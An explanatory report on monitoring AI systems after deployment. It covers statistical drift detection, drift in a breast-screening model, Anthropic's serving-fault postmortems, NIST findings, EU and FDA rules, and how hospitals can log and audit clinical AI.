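Conditional conformal martingales, proposed by Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, compare every new case with the same fixed reference data. ("Martingale" is the mathematical name for the stake in a fair game.) This creates another problem, because a fixed sample has quirks. If its patients happen to be slightly younger than the hospital's usual patients, a gambler could get steadily richer by betting that new patients will look old, although nothing has changed. Shaer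 and colleagues therefore charge a fee on every bet, large enough to cover the likely error in the reference data. One standard formula for that error is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of reference cases and δ is the chance that the true error is larger. With 1,000 cases and δ at 5%, the error is about 0.043, so new cases have to move by more than four percentile points on average before the bet pays. With 100 cases, they have to move by about 14. The δ also adds to the false-alarm rate. If α and δ are both 5%, the total chance of a false alarm could be as high as 9.75%.

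Long quiet periods cause a further delay, because every losing bet shrinks the stake. In the bet on patients' ages, if half of the patients are 70 or older from the start, it typically takes about 13 patients to raise an alarm. But if the hospital has 100 ordinary patients first, the stake falls to less than a billionth, and it then takes about 110 patients from the new mix to reach 20 and raise an alarm. Shaer and colleagues reduce the losses by making no bet when the evidence is weak, but the best setting depends on how long the quiet period lasts, which nobody knows in advance.

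*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) divides the stake among many gamblers, one of whom starts betting after each new case. Those who haven't started have lost nothing, so when a shift comes, one of them can bet on it with an untouched share. The false-alarm limit still holds because all the shares come from one original stake.

In one experiment, the researchers monitored how uncertain an image classifier was about each picture. They showed it 8,000 clean images, then images corrupted by, for example, noise or blur. With 1,000 reference images, the new method took a median of 51 images to detect the change, compared with 245 for Shaer's method. Within 100 images, the new method had detected 82% of the shifts, while Shaer's method and the standard test had detected none.

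In simulated data, the median delay of Shaer's method rose from 24 cases for an immediate shift to 216 for a shift after 4,000 normal cases. The new method's delay rose by only two to four cases each time the run of normal cases before the shift became about 2.7 times as long. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay must grow somewhat for any method with this kind of false-alarm limit. In both experiments, every method kept its false-alarm rate below the 5% target except the standard test with 4,000 reference images, which reached 10%.

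This method needs no outcomes, but it can detect only shifts that change the number it monitors, so it would miss the concept shift in the sepsis example. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) reports better detection than Shaer's method. It also proves that a fixed number of reference cases limits how reliably any method of this general kind can detect a shift, no matter how many new cases are added. A hospital should therefore store plenty of normal cases for reference before it starts monitoring.

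### A few true outcomes and many estimated ones

A hospital may be able to find out some outcomes early by paying specialists to review a small sample of cases. Prediction-powered risk monitoring combines those reviews with a second model's guesses about all the other cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate, in its simplest form, as

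estimated errors among unreviewed cases + (true errors − estimated errors) among reviewed cases

Suppose specialists review 50 of 800 cases and find that the sepsis model was wrong in eight (16%). The second model flagged five of those errors (10% of the 50 cases) and no correct cases. It flags errors in 12% of the 750 unreviewed cases. The corrected estimate of the sepsis model's error rate is 12% + (16% − 10%) = 18%, where the part in brackets corrects the second model's bias.

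The 50 reviews alone would give an error rate with a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. Adding the guesses reduces that to 3.6, which is about as precise as reviewing 106 cases. The gain depends on how often the second model agrees with the specialists. A poor second model doesn't bias the result, as long as the hospital chooses the reviewed cases at random. If specialists looked only at cases that seemed suspicious, the correction would be wrong for the rest.

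The alarm goes off when the average error rate since monitoring began is clearly above the original rate plus a tolerance. Zhang and colleagues tested this with one true outcome and 15 estimated ones at each step. In the first test, they added more and more noise to the images a classifier had to label. In the second, they gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 on.

| | Images | Language model |
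|---|---|---|
| Average error rate passes the limit | step 600 | step 280 |
| Alarm, true and estimated outcomes | about step 760 | about step 500 |
| Alarm, true outcomes only | about step 800 | about step 530 |

The estimated outcomes shortened the delay from about 200 steps to 160 for images and from about 250 to 220 for the language model. This improvement is useful but modest, given that the monitor had 16 times as many cases to work with. A method that used no true outcomes raised no alarm during the image test. Better estimates led to earlier alarms. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm for the language model came at about step 450, compared with step 509 for a much smaller model.

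False alarms stayed below the target of 15% in a separate test with no harmful shift. But the standard settings in these experiments allowed a total false-alarm risk of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would delay the alarms. At one review a day, a delay of 220 steps is more than seven months. A hospital that wants to detect a shift within a month would have to review several cases a day or accept that it will detect only large shifts.

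### A drift that monitoring caught

Google researchers and British hospitals saw a shift when they ran Google's breast-screening model silently at 12 sites in London. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,266 women screened between November 2023 and February 2024. The team had set the model's thresholds using images from about 2016. It planned to review the thresholds after two weeks, long before it could know which women would develop interval cancers.

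The team therefore monitored the recall rate, the share of women the model would have called back for more tests. It wanted this rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first radiologist's.

| | Service 1: model | Service 1: radiologist | Service 2: model | Service 2: radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

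The original thresholds would have sent far too many women for further tests. The adjustment brought the first service to the target, but the second was still more than five points above the radiologist. The model's AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so it still ranked women well and the problem was mostly the threshold. The researchers suspect that newer X-ray machines, changes in how radiologists read the images and a different mix of women caused the problem.

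Accuracy figures would have been a poor early warning because the whole study found only 73 cancers, 23 of them at the first service. With 23 cases, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Recall rates are based on every woman screened, so they become informative much sooner, although they also varied a lot from week to week.

Small technical changes can have large effects on such models. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) describes a software upgrade to X-ray equipment that roughly tripled a commercial AI model's recall rate, which a new threshold then brought down from 47.7% to 13.0%. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) found up to seven software versions in use across the UK for a single model of machine. Each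 image file records the software version, so a hospital could run the AI on a set of test images after every upgrade instead of waiting for the recall rate to rise.

### A failure that monitoring missed

In 2025, Anthropic's own tests missed a fault in how it served its Claude language models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that from 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong type of server, which made the answers worse. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Two other bugs also appeared that month. Users complained from early August, but the company began a full investigation only late in the month and fixed the routing on 4 September.

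The company says its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and that it relied too much on noisy tests. An average success rate can hide a fault like this. Suppose, for illustration, that the model succeeds on 80% of ordinary requests and 40% of misrouted ones. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall success rate by 0.32 percentage points. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 245,000 requests from before the fault and as many from after it. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 700 from each period would be enough.

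More tests would not have helped if they bypassed the faulty routing. Anthropic has since decided to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. Monitoring each type of server separately could also have made the fault easier to find, because the drop on the affected type would have been 40 points.

Better tests did not prevent another failure in spring 2026, when three changes made Anthropic's coding tool worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company's evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems. One change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. In both years, users' complaints led to the investigation. Complaints are a kind of early outcome and can reveal faults nobody thought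 to test for.

### What to do about an alarm

If nothing has changed, a monitor's stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that something has changed. A hospital with 40 such monitors should expect up to two false alarms over their lifetime. It could respond in stages, such as checking the data feed when a stake reaches 5 and calling in specialists at 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of a stake ever reaching 5 is at most 20%.

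Investigation should usually come first, because the cause may be simple. In the Toronto kidney study, most of the model's failure came from a change in image format, which the team could reverse without changing the model. If investigators find that the hospital started using a new scanner or upgraded its software on the day of the alarm, the hospital can test directly whether that change was the cause.

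Recalibration makes sense when the model still ranks cases well but its scores or threshold are off. Kelly and colleagues expect it to be enough for moderate shifts. It is dangerous to recalibrate before knowing why the alert rate rose. In the label-shift example, the hospital might need more alerts because twice as many patients have sepsis, and raising the threshold to restore the old number of alerts would hide that increase. De Vries and colleagues could check their new thresholds against known outcomes, and found that the model would still have recalled 277 of 303 cancers detected at screening.

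Retraining is necessary when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, or when new equipment produces images the model can't interpret. *Retrain or not retrain* proposes using betting tests to decide when to retrain. But an alarm based on inputs doesn't show that retraining will help. Retraining also requires outcomes from after the shift, which may take months to collect and which the old model's advice may have altered.

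Until then, the hospital has to decide whether to keep using the model. Switching it off is best if its advice now does more harm than having none, but sometimes the hospital only needs to stop using part of it. After the concept shift in the sepsis example, the scores are still right for patients aged 70 or older, so the hospital could keep using those and ignore the rest. Switching a model off also requires staff who can take over its work. A screening programme that still has enough radiologists can return to two readers the same day, but one that has cut its staff because of the AI may have to delay screening or keep using a model it no longer trusts.

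## Who has to keep checking after release, and what should they check?

Usually no single organisation sees everything that happens after a hospital switches on a sepsis alert. The developer knows how the model works and when it last changed, but not which patients it scored or what happened to them. The hospital sees the patients and their outcomes but often can't inspect the model. A regulator often sees neither the model nor the patients and depends on what the developer and hospital report.

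In other fields, one company has both kinds of knowledge. A robotaxi company that builds the driving software and runs the cars has the software versions, the mileage and the crash records. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such a company may be both the best-informed and the least independent judge of its own system.

### What NIST found

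The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) in March 2026. For the report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 200 people from government, industry and universities. They sorted monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to a sepsis alert.

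| Category | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Is it still accurate on recent patients? |
| Operations | Do scores arrive on time on every ward? |
| Human factors | How do nurses respond to the pages? |
| Security | Could someone tamper with the data it receives? |
| Compliance | Does the hospital keep the records the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of patients benefit less than others? |

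The main problem was a lack of trusted standards and methods. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, or what to do about an anomaly. True outcomes can be late, expensive to obtain or unavailable, and logs may be scattered across several systems. Companies have little incentive to share incidents, and privacy law may stop them from sharing activity logs. Qualified staff are also hard to find.

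Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers' content, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. The workshops also did not settle who should do the monitoring or who should fix the problems it reveals.

The report collects opinions and published work, and doesn't measure how often monitoring fails or test which methods work best. It is good evidence that practitioners lack methods they trust, but some suitable methods may already exist. The betting tests for drift, for example, provably limit false alarms, but researchers have tried them mostly on stored datasets.

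### What the law requires

The EU AI Act gives the main monitoring duty to the provider, which is usually the developer. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor it, warn the provider of risks and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A breast-screening programme that kept its logs for only six months would delete them long before it could count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

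The Act does not require field trials. Article 60 allows providers to test some high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them, if a national authority approves the plan and staff can reverse or ignore the system's output. Participants must normally give informed consent. A test can last up to six months and can be extended by up to six more.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Separate EU rules already require manufacturers to monitor medical devices after sale.

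A White House budget office memo of April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Rao and colleagues cite it for its rules on continuous monitoring. The memo gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using a system that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memo would cover a sepsis alert in a federal veterans' hospital but not the same alert in a private one.

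The memo leaves out national security systems. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic operational testing of autonomous weapons and new tests after changes to the system. This testing needs independent staff, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office cut to fewer than 50 people.

### What the FDA has done since September 2025

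In September 2025, the FDA asked hospitals and manufacturers how they measure how well AI devices perform in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that developers test many devices mainly on past records or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

The request has so far led to more consultation, plans for guidance and a contract, but no new general duty to monitor AI devices. Manufacturers still have the duties that apply to all medical devices, such as handling complaints and reporting adverse events. Some also have an FDA-authorised plan for future changes.

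In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This would get useful devices to patients sooner, but it is safe only if monitoring can detect the failures that testing before sale would have caught, and NIST's findings give reason to doubt that it can. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the discussion paper is not guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

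Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's top priorities for the next 12 months include drafting guidance on generative AI. The agency also plans to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life.

The FDA is also paying for some monitoring. In December 2026, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety non-profit, announced a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals for an advisory group until March 2027. If data collection begins only after that, the first full year of results will not be ready before spring 2028.

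### What to write down for each case

A hospital can keep a useful record without waiting for regulators. It should store the same five things for every patient the model scores, including patients who did not trigger an alert.

| What to store | Example | What the hospital can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Version 2.1, threshold 6 | Whether results changed after an update |
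| Input, as the model received it | Heart rate 118, blood result missing | Whether a poor score came from late or missing data |
| Output, and when staff saw it | Score 9 at 10:15, page at 10:16 | Whether alerts are accurate and on time |
| What the person did, and why | Nurse dismissed the page because the patient was already on antibiotics | Whether staff ignored the alert or didn't need it |
| Outcome, and how staff determined it | Sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, patient survived | Whether accuracy is changing under a fixed definition |

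The hospital may need the vendor's help with the first item, because many products run on another company's language model, which can change without the hospital knowing. Covington notes that the FDA has asked how device makers could detect such changes, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

The record is of little use unless someone can act on it. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urges hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene, including by overriding a single result, suspending the tool across a unit or determining when it is safe to use again.

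Schabacker also doubts that human review provides much protection if nobody checks the reviewers. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray the AI has read, but a quick glance may miss serious errors. The hospital can use the record to estimate how many errors clinicians catch. If experts later find 20 AI errors in a random sample of cases, and clinicians had corrected 12 of them, the estimate is about 60%, although 20 errors are too few for a precise figure.

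### How many cases should experts review?

The sample has to be random because staff tend to report errors that are easy to notice. If the model misses a patient's sepsis, staff may not report it, since nobody knows that an alert should have fired.

Suppose experts review 300 random cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

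(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If experts review 300 cases and find no errors, the error rate is probably below about 1%, according to the rule of three. One error would raise that limit to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to about 2.1%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, experts would have to review about 3,000 cases without finding an error.

A limit of 1% can still allow a lot of harm, because a system that handles 100,000 cases a year could make up to 1,000 errors. The calculation also assumes that the experts notice every error. If they notice only 70%, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.4%. If the vendor updated the model halfway through the sample, only 150 of the cases come from the current version, so its limit is 2%.

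The rule is least reassuring when the event is rare. In the earlier example of a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, the alert correctly flags 18 of every 1,000 patients and leaves 884 unflagged. Suppose experts review 300 unflagged patients and find no missed sepsis. Up to 1% of the 884, or about nine patients, could still have had it. The alert might then have caught only 18 of 27 cases, a sensitivity of 67%. Experts can learn more from the same number of reviews by choosing more patients whose scores were just below the threshold, as long as analysts weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

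### A record of work given to AI agents

An organisation can keep the same kind of record for work it gives to AI agents. In an invented example, an AI company assigns its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It finds that they complete 46% of these tasks without help, up from 23% seven months earlier. The success rate varies by type of work, from 25% for writing code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

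Unlike benchmark scores, such figures come from work that somebody wanted done. The breakdown is also more useful than an average to a manager deciding what to delegate. But staff choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices can change as the agents improve. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were writing this kind of code, the average success rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to 80% of the tasks, the average would rise to 68% even if the agents had not improved. Staff might instead start to delegate harder tasks, which would hide improvement in the agents.

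A success rate also doesn't show how much time the agents save. For example, if an agent fails at a task that takes a person three hours, the person may have to do the whole task from scratch.

| Time to check the agent's work | Average time at 25% success | Average time at 79% success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 hours 45 minutes | about 1 hour 8 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3 hours 15 minutes | about 1 hour 38 minutes |

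In this example, delegating a task with a 25% success rate saves 15 minutes if checking is quick and wastes 15 minutes if it is slow. The company would need to record checking and repair time to know which happens. To find out whether the agents speed up research as a whole, it would also need to compare work done with them to similar work done without them. METR's experience suggests this would be difficult, because developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

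### When compliance records pass for evaluation

Lin and colleagues argue that people often treat records kept for regulators as if they could show which system is better. Their main example is automated driving. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report "disengagements", instances when the automated system stopped driving during a test. The state did not intend the reports for ranking companies, which tested on different roads and in different conditions. A national crash database has a similar problem because it does not adjust for how far each company's cars drove.

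Error counts can also mislead when comparing hospitals that use AI. Suppose one hospital reports 20 harmful errors after using a system on 40,000 patients, and another reports eight after using it on 8,000. The second hospital reported fewer errors, but its rate is twice as high, at 10 per 10,000 patients compared with 5. Even these rates may not be comparable, because the first hospital might have healthier patients, or staff at the second might report a larger share of the errors they see.

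AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA, 60 of which had recalls. A recall happens only after someone notices a fault, and faults are less likely to be noticed in a device that few hospitals use, so the lack of a recall doesn't show that the other 890 work well. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This may reflect weak testing before sale, but many of the devices were too new to have had a later recall.

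Dividing crashes by miles driven helps but may not be enough. Lin and colleagues discuss a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with estimates for human drivers. This comparison is more informative than a crash count, but it is valid only for similar roads and conditions. It also provides little evidence about deaths. By the rule of three, 7.14 million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above about 42 per 100 million miles, while the rate for US drivers is a little over one.

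The proposed remedy is an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators first state the claim they want to test. They then specify what they will measure, how much use it covers, the conditions it applies to, how events enter the record and who controls the data. They have to do this before release, because a company that never logged mileage or patient numbers may not be able to recover them. The paper argues for these contracts but does not test whether they lead to better decisions. Compliance records are still useful for finding faults, even if they can't show which system is safer.

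### Who should pay for the checking?

Hospitals and manufacturers both worry about the burden of monitoring. The American Hospital Association (AHA) told the FDA that monitoring should be proportionate to risk and that vendors should be responsible for the tools they sell. AHA (2025) says some rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor AI, and many such hospitals have not adopted it. Strict monitoring duties could therefore keep useful tools away from patients who already have less access to care.

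The AHA also wants the FDA to exempt decision-support tools whose recommendations a clinician reviews independently. The exemption depends on that review being effective, which Schabacker questions. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, physicians judged that most of the clinicians' responses to serious alerts were unjustified.

Manufacturers' groups argue that existing quality systems are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes several that point to current rules on complaints and monitoring after sale. Complaints can be a good way to find visible faults, as they were when Anthropic's models got worse, but they are a poor way to find missed cases. The AHA says the FDA's adverse-event form has categories for malfunction, injury and death, but none for problems specific to AI, such as a mismatch between the training data and the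 patients.

A basic audit of one model takes only 50 hours if it covers 300 cases at ten minutes each. Doing this for 20 models would take a hospital about 1,000 hours a year, roughly half of one full-time job. Reviewing only the riskier models each year would take less time.

Small hospitals also have too few cases, which money alone can't fix. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 2% sees about 20 cases a year. If the alert catches 60% of them, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. Ten such hospitals could reduce the margin to about seven points by pooling their records. The vendor or a body such as ECRI could do the analysis, but the hospitals would need to use the same model version and definition of sepsis. Each would still have to check its own data feed and response times, because the average for all ten could easily hide a fault at one.
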